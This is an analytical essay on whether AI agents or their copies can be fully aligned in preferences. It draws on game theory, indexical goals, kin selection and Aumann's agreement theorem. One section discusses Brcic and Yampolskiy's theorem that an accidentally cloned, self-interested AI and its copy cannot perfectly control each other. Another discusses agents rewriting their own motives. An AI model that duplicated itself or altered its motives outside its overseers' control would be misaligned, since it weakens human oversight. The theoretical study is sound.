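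A little algebra confirms the earlier point that an AI can share two people's preferences only if they share each other's. Suppose an AI with utility function $u$ has the same preferences as Ines and the same preferences as Ruth. Then, for some positive $a$ and $c$,

$$u_{\text{Ines}} = a\,u + b, \qquad u_{\text{Ruth}} = c\,u + d .$$

Solving the first equation for $u$ and substituting it into the second gives

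$$u_{\text{Ruth}} = \frac{c}{a}\,u_{\text{Ines}} + \left(d - \frac{bc}{a}\right).$$

If an AI were fully aligned with both Ines and Ruth, then Ines and Ruth would have the same preferences, since $c/a$ is positive. So full alignment is *transitive*: if one agent is fully aligned with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is fully aligned with the third. Ines and Ruth are not fully aligned with each other, so no AI can be fully aligned with both.

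A similar limit applies to partial alignment. The distance from Ines to Ruth can't be more than the distance from Ines to the AI plus the distance from the AI to Ruth. In terms of individual alignment, this means

$$IA(\text{Ines}, \text{AI}) + IA(\text{Ruth}, \text{AI}) \le 1 + IA(\text{Ines}, \text{Ruth}).$$

Ines and Ruth score 0.89 with each other, so an AI can't score above about 0.94 with both. An AI that values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, halfway between them, comes very close to this limit, but it will still sometimes disappoint one of them. If the risky contractor has a 55 per cent chance of finishing this year, the AI and Ruth prefer to take the risk, while Ines prefers the safe contractor. At 45 per cent, the AI switches to the safe contractor, but Ruth would still take the risk. How much weight each person should get is a separate design question.

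Transitivity implies that an AI can be fully aligned with two people only if they have the same preferences. This may seem to favour the identity claim, because it explains why an AI can't fully serve two people who disagree, but it doesn't require them to be the same agent. Ines, Tom and the AI could be three separate agents with the same ranking, and the AI would then be fully aligned with both people, at least about the bridge.

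### When agents are nearly aligned

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which the small difference between full and nearly full alignment matters. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a private bonus of 4 if its own part is the weaker one. If both parts are equally good, each agent gets half the bonus.

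If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because the service loses one point of quality and the agent gains two points of bonus. The same temptation exists at every level:

| Both agents choose | Each gets | An agent that drops one level gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | (no lower level) | |

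In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also reach this outcome if they used only the learning agent's own payoff.

Without the bonus, both agents would care only about the quality of the service, so they would be fully aligned. Neither could any longer gain by leaving the best outcome, where both choose 7. But other outcomes would also be stable, so the agents might not reach the best one.

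With only eight quality levels, the agents in the original game seem less aligned than Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest. They call the agents almost perfectly aligned because their payoffs are never more than 4 apart, but payoffs only range from 0 to 10. Across the 64 combinations of choices, the two agents' payoffs are practically uncorrelated, and their collective alignment, calculated as for the cars, is only about 0.29.

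Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in a footnote that the example becomes much stronger with more levels. With the same bonus, collective alignment is about 0.92 for a hundred levels and about 0.99 for a thousand. Yet the only equilibrium still gives each agent 2, when each could have had 101 in the hundred-level game and 1,001 in the thousand-level game. Sourbut and colleagues used the same kind of game to prove a general version: as the number of choices grows, collective alignment approaches 1, while the share of possible welfare lost at the only equilibrium approaches 100 per cent. This happens even if each agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and makes no mistakes.

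This fits their earlier result about the gap between ideal and achievable welfare. High collective alignment guarantees that a nearly ideal outcome exists, but not that the agents will reach it.

A small conflict isn't always so destructive. In the eight-level game, an agent that drops a level loses one point of quality and gains half the bonus, so neither agent has a reason to drop a level if the bonus is below 2. But if the agents could adjust quality in smaller steps, a smaller bonus would give them a reason to lower quality, and with fine enough steps any bonus would. So to predict how badly a remaining disagreement will turn out, one has to know what choices the agents face as well as their alignment score.

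### Which outcomes, and how anyone knows the preferences

All these measures compare preferences over a given list of outcomes. Suppose roadworks always close one of the two roads. The cars then share either the autobahn, with payoffs of 3 each, or the beachfront, with payoffs of 0 each. They are fully aligned over those two outcomes. When both roads are open again, their conflict returns, although neither car has changed.

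A measure of how far two agents' preferences agree should count even outcomes that are unlikely to occur. If it gives some outcomes no weight, two agents can get a perfect score while disagreeing about those outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only equilibria and decided against it, because how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree.

Whenever two agents score 1, a defender of the claim can say that a longer list would reveal a conflict. But the defender still has to name such a conflict or give a general reason why there must be one.

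The measures also require knowing the agents' utilities, which nobody can observe directly in most agents. Sourbut and colleagues tested how well they could estimate each measure from a sample of outcomes, using 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes each. They found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and those outcomes may never appear in the data. However, they had the players' exact utilities for each sampled outcome. An observer of real agents usually sees only choices or answers to questions, and has to infer the utilities from those.

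*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an attempt to compare the preferences of large language models. The researchers inferred a utility function for each model and compared the functions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities. Larger models also came closer to valuing each gamble at its expected value, and a model that departs far from this rule has no utility function to compare.

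Growing similarity is still far from full alignment. An estimate from a limited sample cannot distinguish a true score of 1 from a score of 0.99, and much can depend on that difference, as in the quality game. Measurement can therefore rule out full alignment, by finding a single outcome or gamble that the two agents rank differently, but it can't confirm it. The best evidence of full alignment would come from knowing how the agents were built, for example that engineers gave both route planners the same objective and that the planners pursue nothing else.

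### Conflict across a whole population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) instead defines misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population hold conflicting goals. The paper measures it separately for each *problem area*, such as grocery shopping or road safety, because two agents may agree in one area and conflict in another. Each pair of goals has a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Each agent also has a weight for how much it cares about the area, and the model multiplies each conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights.

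One of their examples involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. In grocery shopping, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit, and the system is designed to maximise the value of each purchase. These goals hardly conflict, and the misalignment score is 0.09. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, while the retailer wants to clear its stock. The score is 0.42, mostly because of the conflict between the customer and the recommendation system. The average score for the two areas is 0.26.

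This is a convenient way to describe a large population of humans and AI systems, and it does not require a complete utility function for anyone. But the score depends heavily on the values the analyst puts in. Kierans and colleagues also model a self-driving car and a pedestrian in an emergency, across eight areas such as avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Even if their goals conflict totally in every area, one car and one pedestrian score only about 0.21, because at least one of them cares little about most of the areas. The average can therefore be low even when two agents conflict seriously over what matters most.

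The score also depends on the composition of the population. If a large population divides evenly into two camps with mutually exclusive goals, the score is about 0.5 even when everyone cares as much as possible, because about half of all randomly drawn pairs come from the same camp.

For testing full alignment, the main difference from Sourbut and colleagues' measures is that a perfect score, a misalignment of zero, means only that no goals conflict. This is much weaker than having the same preferences. A gardener who wants the roses watered and a neighbour who wants the fence painted would score zero if both jobs could be done, but they would disagree about which to do if there were time for only one. An agent with no goal in an area also scores zero with everyone in that area.

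The model also assumes that no goal conflicts with itself, so the misalignment it calculates depends on what the analyst counts as the same goal. If the analyst records "enrich the account you manage" as the goal of both copies of the trading program, their misalignment is zero, even though each copy tries to enrich a different account.

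## Checking for goals that refer to the agent itself

The two copies of the trading program have identical code but conflict because "you" in their instruction refers to a different program in each copy. Philosophers call words like "you", "I", "my", "here" and "now" *indexicals*. The content of an *indexical goal* depends on who holds it, while an *impersonal goal*, such as "a cure is found", has the same content whoever holds it.

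### The same words with different contents

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, who turned out to be Perry himself. He had believed that someone was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The same sentence would have been false if another shopper had said it. Perry also argued that no description could replace "I". For example, the belief that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making a mess would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was that philosopher.

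Perry's examples are about belief, but *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) gave an account that also covers desire. *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Turner 2009) explains that, on Lewis's view, the content of a desire is a property that the person wants to have. On the orthodox view, the content is a proposition, such as that the town gets a bridge. Lewis imagined two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest, who know every fact about their world except which of the two gods they are. If both wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, they would want the same property, but only one of them could have it.

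Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objected that people have many desires that involve ranking outcomes in which they don't exist. For example, a woman can prefer one world without her to another because it has fewer wars, even though she has no properties in either. So a method for comparing agents should let them rank whole outcomes, including those in which they don't exist, and use each agent's identity only to settle what words like "my" refer to.

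Philosophers still dispute whether explaining action requires indexicals, and *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) defends the view that some are essential. Testing for alignment doesn't require settling this dispute, because the test compares which outcomes the agents prefer, not how they think of themselves.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) applies the point to copies of an agent. Two nationalists may both believe in "my country, right or wrong" and still have different preferences because they live in different countries. If we replace "my country" with the name of each man's country, their beliefs are no longer identical. Similarly, two selfish copies may both want "everything to me" but disagree about which outcomes are better.

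### A goal with two inputs

We can write a goal as a function $f(w, h)$, where $w$ is an outcome and $h$ is the agent that holds the goal. Copying a program copies $f$, but each copy supplies its own $h$. The utility functions of two copies are therefore

$$u_1(w) = f(w, 1), \qquad u_2(w) = f(w, 2).$$

The copies are fully aligned only if these give the same preferences, which means that for some positive $a$ and some $b$,

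$$f(w, 2) = a\,f(w, 1) + b \quad \text{for every outcome } w.$$

An impersonal goal always passes this test, because $h$ makes no difference to it. An indexical goal usually fails.

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, gave the example of a program that aims to gain resources. Two copies that share an environment will push it towards different states, so they optimise different functions of the world. Robert Miles explained why in a comment on the post. Code that contains "me" assigns numbers to states of the world only once someone specifies which agent is running it. Another commenter compared this to two clones who each want dollars in their own wallet.

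An agent's goal can refer to the agent itself even if its code contains no word like "me". Linda Linsefors pointed out in the same discussion that two agents that learn from rewards will each pursue their own reward signal, and the two signals are physically separate. Chris van Merwijk went further, suggesting that being in different places is enough to give even two identical worms different utility functions, and that this is probably true of almost all possible agents. Another commenter objected that the worms might be optimising the same function by taking different actions. This objection seems right, since two firefighters at opposite ends of a building may both want only to put the fire out, even though their locations affect what each can do. Even if van Merwijk is right about almost all agents, the rare exceptions would be enough to refute the claim that two agents must be the same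 agent to be fully aligned.

Selfish agents can also differ in how their goals refer to them. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, listed three possible designs, which give different results when someone copies the agent:

- **The agent values its own perceptions.** Each copy then cares about what comes in through its own sensors, so their preferences differ.
- **The agent's utility function contains a fixed, detailed description of the agent.** If the description fits only the original, the copy will also work for the original's benefit. The two are then fully aligned, although the design was meant to be selfish.
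- **The agent starts by caring about everyone, and stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observations.** The copies agree until they observe different things.

A comment on the essay compares the ordinary way of referring to oneself to a file offset, a stored number that marks where some data begins in a computer's files. If someone moves the number to another computer, it points to different data.

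### Dividing ten units

Suppose two copies have to divide 10 units of computing time. Copy 1 gets $x_1$ units and copy 2 gets $x_2$, with $x_1 + x_2 = 10$. If each copy wants as much time as possible for itself, then

$$u_1 = x_1, \qquad u_2 = x_2 = 10 - u_1 .$$

Multiplying $u_1$ by $-1$ gives $u_2$, so the copies have exactly opposite preferences despite having the same code. Their individual alignment is therefore 0.

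If each copy instead wants a certain theorem proved, both can assign 1 to outcomes with a proof and 0 to outcomes without one, so their preferences are identical. If they also agree about how likely each division of the computing time is to produce a proof, they will agree about who should get the time, even if the best plan is to give all of it to copy 1.

Scarcity makes selfish copies less aligned, but their preferences differ even without it. Suppose there is enough computing time for each copy to have anything from 0 to 10 units, whatever the other gets, so they don't have to compete for it. Copy 1 still prefers getting 10 units while copy 2 gets none to the reverse, and copy 2 has the opposite preference. Their individual alignment over all these outcomes is 0.29, the same as for two agents whose utilities are unrelated.

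### How much each must care about the other

Most agents that care about themselves also care somewhat about others. Suppose each copy gives the other's share a weight $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$u_1 = x_1 + r x_2, \qquad u_2 = r x_1 + x_2 .$$

When $r$ is 0, the copies are entirely selfish. To find the values of $r$ that make them fully aligned, we look for a positive $a$ and a constant $b$ such that $u_2 = a u_1 + b$ for every outcome:

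1. Substituting gives $r x_1 + x_2 = a x_1 + a r x_2 + b$.
2. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ can vary independently, the equation holds everywhere only if the multipliers of $x_1$ match and the multipliers of $x_2$ match. So $r = a$ and $1 = a r$.
3. Together these give $r^2 = 1$, and since $r$ is not negative, $r = 1$.

So the copies are fully aligned over all outcomes only if each cares about the other exactly as much as about itself. The table gives their individual alignment for several values of $r$, calculated the same way as for the bridge.

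| Weight on the other's share | Shares vary freely from 0 to 10 | Shares always add up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (both are indifferent) |

The zeros in the last column reflect the fact that the copies disagree about every division, even when $r$ is 0.9. At that value, moving a unit from copy 2 to copy 1 raises $u_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $u_2$ by 0.1. Much less is at stake than at lower values of $r$, so a shared interest in something else could easily outweigh the disagreement. At $r = 1$, neither copy minds how they divide the units.

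The weights have to be equal here only because copies treat each other symmetrically. If agent 1 gives agent 2's share a weight of $r_1$, and agent 2 gives agent 1's share a weight of $r_2$, the same steps give $r_1 r_2 = 1$. For example, a mother who gives her son's income twice the weight of her own is fully aligned with a son who gives her income half the weight of his own, because both value a pound for the son as much as two pounds for the mother.

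Circumstances can also align agents who don't care about each other, as roadworks did for the two self-driving cars. Suppose the system always gives both copies equal computing time, so that $x_1 = x_2$. Each copy then has a utility of $(1 + r)x_1$, and they agree about every available outcome whatever the value of $r$.

### Sympathy and kinship

Economists have used weights like $r$ since the nineteenth century. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth considered two bargainers who each maximise their own utility plus a fraction of the other's, which he called a coefficient of effective sympathy. He noted that as the coefficients rise towards 1, the range of bargains they might settle on narrows to the point where the sum of their utilities is greatest. At 1, both are maximising that sum.

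In biology, W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection (*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour*, 1964) uses a similar formula. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are numbers of offspring, and $r$ is *relatedness*, a measure of how likely two organisms are to share a gene through common descent. Natural selection favours helping a relative when $rB > C$, where $B$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has and $C$ is the number the helper loses. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

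Suppose an act would leave one animal with 2 fewer offspring and another with 3 more. If the two are full siblings, selection does not favour performing the act, because half of 3 is less than 2. But it favours the recipient trying to get the help, because 3 is more than half of 2. Their evolutionary interests therefore conflict. If the two are clones, the gain of 3 outweighs the loss of 2 for both, and the same is true of any transfer that raises their total number of offspring.

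Some clones make extreme sacrifices for one another. The parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays an egg inside a moth's egg, and the wasp's egg divides into a thousand or more genetically identical embryos. Some of these become soldier larvae, which attack competitors inside the caterpillar and die without reproducing.

This supports the idea that copies are aligned, but only for one kind of objective. In Hamilton's theory, the objective is the number of copies of a gene that survive, whichever bodies carry them, so for clones it doesn't refer to any particular individual. An animal's desires can be about itself even if its genes are identical to another's. Human identical twins also have a relatedness of 1, but both may want to inherit the same house from their parents. Likewise, a program's goal can have nothing to do with how many copies of its code exist.

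### The misaligned-embodiment theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy consider selfish copies in a result they call *misaligned embodiment*. They imagine that someone clones an agent by mistake. A network transfer might create a copy on a new machine but fail to delete the original, or an agent made of several coordinated parts, each with the same code, might lose the connection between them. They assume that a reward calculation describes the agent's tendencies accurately, and that increasing the reward uses up some scarce resource. They then define three terms:

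- **Locus of self:** roughly, the place that contains all the information the agent uses to calculate its reward. This could be one running copy, every copy of the program, a larger group such as a nation, another agent such as a master, or everything.
- **Self-interested:** an agent is self-interested when its locus of self is its own *embodiment*, meaning that one running copy.
- **Reward mirroring:** two agents mirror rewards when they have identical rewards, calculated only from objective information they share.

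The theorem states that if someone mistakenly clones a self-interested agent A to produce B, neither can perfectly control the other. Control here means influencing another agent so as to bring about the states one wants. The proof sketch runs roughly as follows:

1. A and B function identically, so neither has a special disposition to obey the other.
2. Both are self-interested, so neither will simply carry out the other's orders, whether it takes them literally or interprets them with common sense.
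3. Nor can A rely on B to infer and serve A's intentions, because both want the same scarce resource for themselves.
4. So neither has perfect control over the other.

Brcic and Yampolskiy call this a sketch, and it has gaps. Self-interested agents often obey orders when someone pays or threatens them, and Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves allow that one clone might control the other in some circumstances. In step 3, they say only that control through shared aims is "not guaranteed", not that it is impossible. The sketch also leaves out delegated control, listed elsewhere in the paper, where an agent decides for itself what would be best for another in the long term.

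More importantly, the theorem is about control, and agents can be aligned without being able to control each other. Two friends who want the same thing may be unable to control each other, and a prison guard can control a prisoner who wants to escape. The division of 10 units gives the result about preferences that the theorem lacks, without assuming anything about who controls whom.

The theorem's two main assumptions can be tested by dropping them one at a time. Without scarcity, each clone can satisfy itself without depriving the other, so step 3 no longer gives a reason for conflict. But the clones would still rank some outcomes differently, as with the ample computing time. If they mirror each other's rewards instead, they have identical preferences however scarce the resource is, as long as each wants nothing beyond its reward.

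Two copies of an agent can conflict when their reward depends on which copy receives it. Private information is one way for that to happen, but copies can also conflict without it, and having it doesn't guarantee conflict. Two copies could calculate their rewards from one public list of bank balances and still conflict, if each copy's reward were the balance of its own account. By contrast, two copies reading separate thermometers in the same room would agree if both wanted the room to be at 20 degrees, both thermometers were accurate, and the copies cared about the room and not about the readings.

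Brcic and Yampolskiy say that clones could achieve alignment if their locus of self expanded to include new copies of the same program. The clones would then have to recognise which agents were copies, and might accept an intruder by mistake.

### Two ways to be selfish

Even a selfish agent has to decide who counts as "me". Armstrong discusses a puzzle in which an experimenter flips a fair coin to decide how many people to create. If it lands tails, the experimenter creates both Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names and wake in separate, identical rooms. If it lands heads, the experimenter creates only one of them, chosen with equal probability. Without knowing how the coin landed, anyone who wakes can pay $X$ pounds for a coupon that is worth £1 if it landed tails. Because the two are identical, they make the same choice.

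Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. If Beauty is *physically* selfish, she cares only about the person with her own body. If she is *psychologically* selfish, she also cares about Snow White in a world where Snow White exists without her, because Snow White is psychologically identical to her. In a world with both of them, either kind of Beauty cares only about herself. Her utilities, if everyone who wakes buys the coupon, are:

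| World | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | $-X$ | $-X$ |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | $-X$ |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | $1 - X$ | $1 - X$ |

The expected utility of buying is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{4}X$ for the physically selfish Beauty and $\tfrac{1}{2} - X$ for the psychologically selfish one. So the first will pay up to about 67 pence and the second up to 50 pence.

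Psychological selfishness removes the disagreement between Beauty and Snow White about the worlds where only one of them exists. But if both exist and there is only one chocolate, each still wants it for herself. Full alignment would require them to care about each other in that world too, or to care only about something impersonal. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that could change their own definition of it would have reason to.

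### Copies that choose alike

One reply is that even selfish copies will cooperate, because each knows that the other will make the same choice. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each copy either cooperates or defects. The table lists copy 1's payoff first.

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Copy 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

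Whatever copy 2 does, copy 1 gets one more point by defecting. *Causal decision theory* tells an agent to consider only what its choice causes, so it recommends defection. Two copies that follow it get 1 each. *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about everything else, including what the other copy will do. If copy 1 thinks there is a probability $p$ that the other will choose as it does, the expected payoffs are

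$$\text{cooperate: } 3p, \qquad \text{defect: } p + 4(1 - p) = 4 - 3p .$$

Cooperation is better whenever $p$ is above two thirds. For perfect copies in identical situations, $p$ is 1, so both cooperate and get 3 each.

Conitzer gives the example of two self-driving cars of the same make that meet and can each drive aggressively or defensively. Aggressive driving is better for each car whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Since the cars run the same algorithm, one may feel that each should drive defensively even for selfish reasons. Conitzer has argued against evidential decision theory on other grounds, but he thinks this reasoning may have some merit. He also notes that the designers can avoid the problem by committing all the cars to defensive driving when they write the algorithm.

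Brcic and Yampolskiy doubt that correlated choice will usually be enough. They say the argument assumes that the game is simple, that both copies face exactly the same conditions, and that identical decision mechanisms go through identical reasoning. They add that humans have quite similar minds but don't reliably cooperate on this basis. The comparison with humans is weak evidence about exact copies, but the conditions do matter. If only one copy gets to divide the 10 units, the other has no matching decision to make, so a selfish copy can keep everything.

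Even when the argument works, it shows only that the copies will act alike. Copy 1's favourite outcome is to defect while copy 2 cooperates, which is the worst outcome for copy 2. Over all four outcomes, their individual alignment is about 0.11, lower than for two agents with unrelated payoffs. If their choices always match, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur, and both copies prefer cooperation. They are fully aligned over those two outcomes for the same reason as the copies that always received equal computing time. But if an operator offered to override one copy's choice so that it cooperated while the other defected, each copy would want the other to be overridden.

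### Agreements made before copying

An agent that expects to be one of two copies may want to settle these conflicts in advance. A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it expects an average of half a unit from the first option and 1 unit from the second, so before the copying it prefers the second. But the copy that gets the choice will take the 1 unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to change its values before it is copied. Correlated choice would not solve this problem, because only one copy has a choice to make.

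Under the formula for partial care, the copy will choose the 2 units for the other if $2r > 1$, so the change must raise $r$ above 0.5 for this decision. An $r$ of 0.6 would not be enough if the options were 1 unit for itself and 1.5 units for the other, although the egoist would still want the copy to choose the 1.5 units. Only $r = 1$ makes the copies choose the larger total in every such case.

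A commenter on Skalse's post, cousin_it, argued that a very smart agent would make this change as soon as it started up, before observing anything. It would replace its selfish goal with a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all its copies, weighting each by its probability of being that copy. All the copies would reason identically at that point, so they would adopt the same sum and become fully aligned. The weights would not have to be equal, as long as every copy used the same ones.

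Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if conflict would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation would, so the argument is not specific to copies. Van Merwijk listed further obstacles. An agent may not know that it has copies. It may need an external device to change its own code, and so be unable to make the change before it has observed anything. Its design may also rule out the change. For example, two human sociopaths could not adopt the average of their utility functions without major changes to their brains.

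An agreement may also change the agents' preferences or only the consequences of acting on them. Armstrong mentions several ways for agents to bind their future selves, including public commitments, money held in escrow, and rewriting their own motives. If two selfish copies will each lose a deposit for taking more than 5 of the 10 units, they may divide the units equally, though each still wants all 10. If they instead rewrote their motives so that each valued the other's share as much as its own, they would be fully aligned.

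Armstrong's principle about commitment holds that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless the future copy forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences even when they are identical, so the principle does not guarantee either result for them. Something else must hold them to the agreement, such as the deposit or the change of motives. Accidental cloning is even harder to handle, because neither copy will have made an agreement unless the agent or its designer planned for the accident.

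## Comparing beliefs and information

Two doctors, Dr Shah and Dr Lund, want the same patient cured and care about nothing else. They have to choose between a new drug and an older treatment. Both think the older treatment works with probability 0.5, but they disagree about the drug. If a cure is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, their expected utilities are:

| | New drug | Older treatment | Choice |
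|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah | 0.7 | 0.5 | New drug |
| Dr Lund | 0.4 | 0.5 | Older treatment |

Both doctors prefer a 70 per cent chance of a cure to a 50 per cent chance, and a 50 per cent chance to a 40 per cent chance. They disagree only about which of these chances the drug offers. So they are fully aligned in the strict sense, which compares gambles with stated probabilities, but not in the sense of making the same choice in every situation.

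One can check that beliefs explain the difference by asking each doctor what they would prescribe if the drug were certain to cure 60 per cent of such patients. Both would choose the drug. If one refused, the doctors would differ in what they want, perhaps because one also cares about side effects.

A difference in belief can be as hard to resolve as a conflict of interest. By Dr Shah's estimate, letting Dr Lund decide lowers the patient's chance of a cure by 20 percentage points, so she has a reason to overrule him. She might even keep quiet about a case where the drug failed if she expected him to give it too much weight. But evidence can end this kind of dispute. Suppose each doctor has treated ten patients with the drug and uses their recovery rate as the estimate. Seven of Dr Shah's patients recovered and four of Dr Lund's. If the doctors share their records and rely on the combined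 rate of 11 in 20, or 55 per cent, both will choose the drug.

### Putting beliefs into the definition

Someone who thinks that differences in information rule out full alignment could reply that agents choose actions, and seldom know the odds. Full alignment would then mean ranking all *actions* in the same order. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate a result by the statistician Leonard Savage that makes this precise. If a person's preferences over actions meet certain conditions, the person ranks each action $x$ by

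$$\nu(x) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(x(s)).$$

Here $p(s)$ is how likely the person thinks it is that the world is in state $s$, $x(s)$ is the outcome of the action in that state, and $u$ is the person's "taste" for outcomes.

Two agents who rank every conceivable action alike must share $p$ as well as $u$, unless they are indifferent between all outcomes. If they gave an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the first would rather bet on the event than on a fair coin, and the second would prefer the coin. This is true even if neither cares about the event itself. For example, if only Dr Shah has heard last night's football score, the doctors will rank some bets on the match differently.

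This definition is so strict that once Dr Shah hears the score, she is no longer fully aligned with her earlier self. So if the definition supports the claim that full alignment requires being the same agent, it also undermines the converse claim that being the same agent guarantees full alignment.

Even under this definition, which requires the same tastes and the same beliefs, two agents could be fully aligned. Two copies of an AI model with the same weights and the same context, for example, have the same information until something different happens to one of them. It's plausible that no two people ever know exactly the same things, because they have separate bodies and pasts, but that isn't true of every possible agent.

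### How talking can remove a disagreement

Agents with different evidence can also come to agree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if two conditions hold:

- **They have a common prior.** Before receiving any private evidence, they would assign the same probabilities to everything.
- **Their current estimates are common knowledge.** Each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

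The proof is short:

1. Let $P$ be the set of all situations that are consistent with what is common knowledge between them.
2. The first person's possible evidence divides $P$ into separate parts. Her estimate is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, $q_1$, in every part.
3. If the event has probability $q_1$ in every part of $P$, it has probability $q_1$ in $P$ as a whole.
4. By the same reasoning, it has probability $q_2$, the second person's estimate, in $P$ as a whole. They have the same prior, so $q_1 = q_2$.

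Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann showed this with an abstract example of four equally likely states. In a medical version, a patient has one of four equally likely strains of an infection, and two doctors have run different tests.

| Strain | Does the drug work? | Dr Shah's test shows | Dr Lund's test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A or B | Not D |
| B | No | A or B | Not D |
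| C | No | C or D | Not D |
| D | Yes | C or D | D |

The patient has strain A. Dr Shah thinks the drug's chance of working is one half, and Dr Lund thinks it is one third. Each can work out the other's estimate. Dr Shah knows that the strain isn't D, so Dr Lund's test must have shown "not D". Dr Lund knows that Dr Shah's estimate is one half whatever her test showed. But he can't tell whether she knows his, because if the strain were C, she couldn't rule out D. So their estimates are not common knowledge, and they can differ. If the older treatment works 40 per cent of the time, Dr Shah will choose the drug and Dr Lund won't.

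Suppose they now tell each other only their estimates. Dr Lund says "one third", which tells Dr Shah nothing new. She then says "one half". If the strain were C, she could have ruled out D from his answer, and she would have said "zero". So Dr Lund rules out C and raises his estimate to one half. Both now choose the drug, though neither has mentioned a test result.

The theorem is only about beliefs. A landlord and a tenant may agree that a court has a 60 per cent chance of ordering an eviction while hoping for opposite verdicts.

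### Why people go on disagreeing

Real people often know one another's opinions well and still disagree. Aumann acknowledged that this might count as evidence against common priors. He mentioned John Harsanyi's opposing view that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought the evidence from real disagreements was inconclusive, because people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

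Exchanging estimates may also take many rounds, because an estimate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea of a coin's bias. One of them will put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds after seeing either one head in one toss or three heads in four. If the other person hears only "two thirds", they can't tell how much weight to give it.

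Even a common prior may not guarantee agreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four assumptions that the proof uses without stating them. It must be common knowledge which prior the people share, that each revises it by the standard rule of probability, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and that each relies only on true evidence. He constructed cases where one of these assumptions fails and two people with a common prior openly disagree. Both people in these cases reason correctly from true evidence, but this isn't common knowledge between them. Lederman thinks this could explain why scientists after decades of debate, or jurors after a long trial, may disagree without being irrational.

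These objections show that agents with the same goal may never come to agree, but not that they must disagree. The argument from information works only if they must disagree, because its conclusion is that no two agents can be fully aligned.

### What agreement costs

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and analyzes how much communication agents need to reach agreement. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and an objective that gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different beliefs about the state, and a *prior distance* $\nu$ measures how far apart these beliefs are. Two agents with the same beliefs would have a distance of 0. The two doctors would have a distance of 0.6 if the only states are that the drug works and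 that it doesn't.

The agents take turns announcing the score they expect, and everyone who hears a surprising announcement rules out some states. They have agreed when their expected scores on every task differ by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability below $\delta$.

Nayebi proved a lower and an upper limit on the cost. In the worst cases, any method needs to exchange at least on the order of

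$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits.}$$

One particular method always succeeds, given agents that reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, within on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2} \text{ messages.}$$

The formulas leave out constant multipliers, so they show how fast the cost grows but not its exact size.

| Change | Effect on the lower limit | Effect on the upper limit |
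|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tasks | 2 times | First term 2 times, second term 8 times |
| Twice as many agents | 4 times | First term 4 times, second term 128 times |
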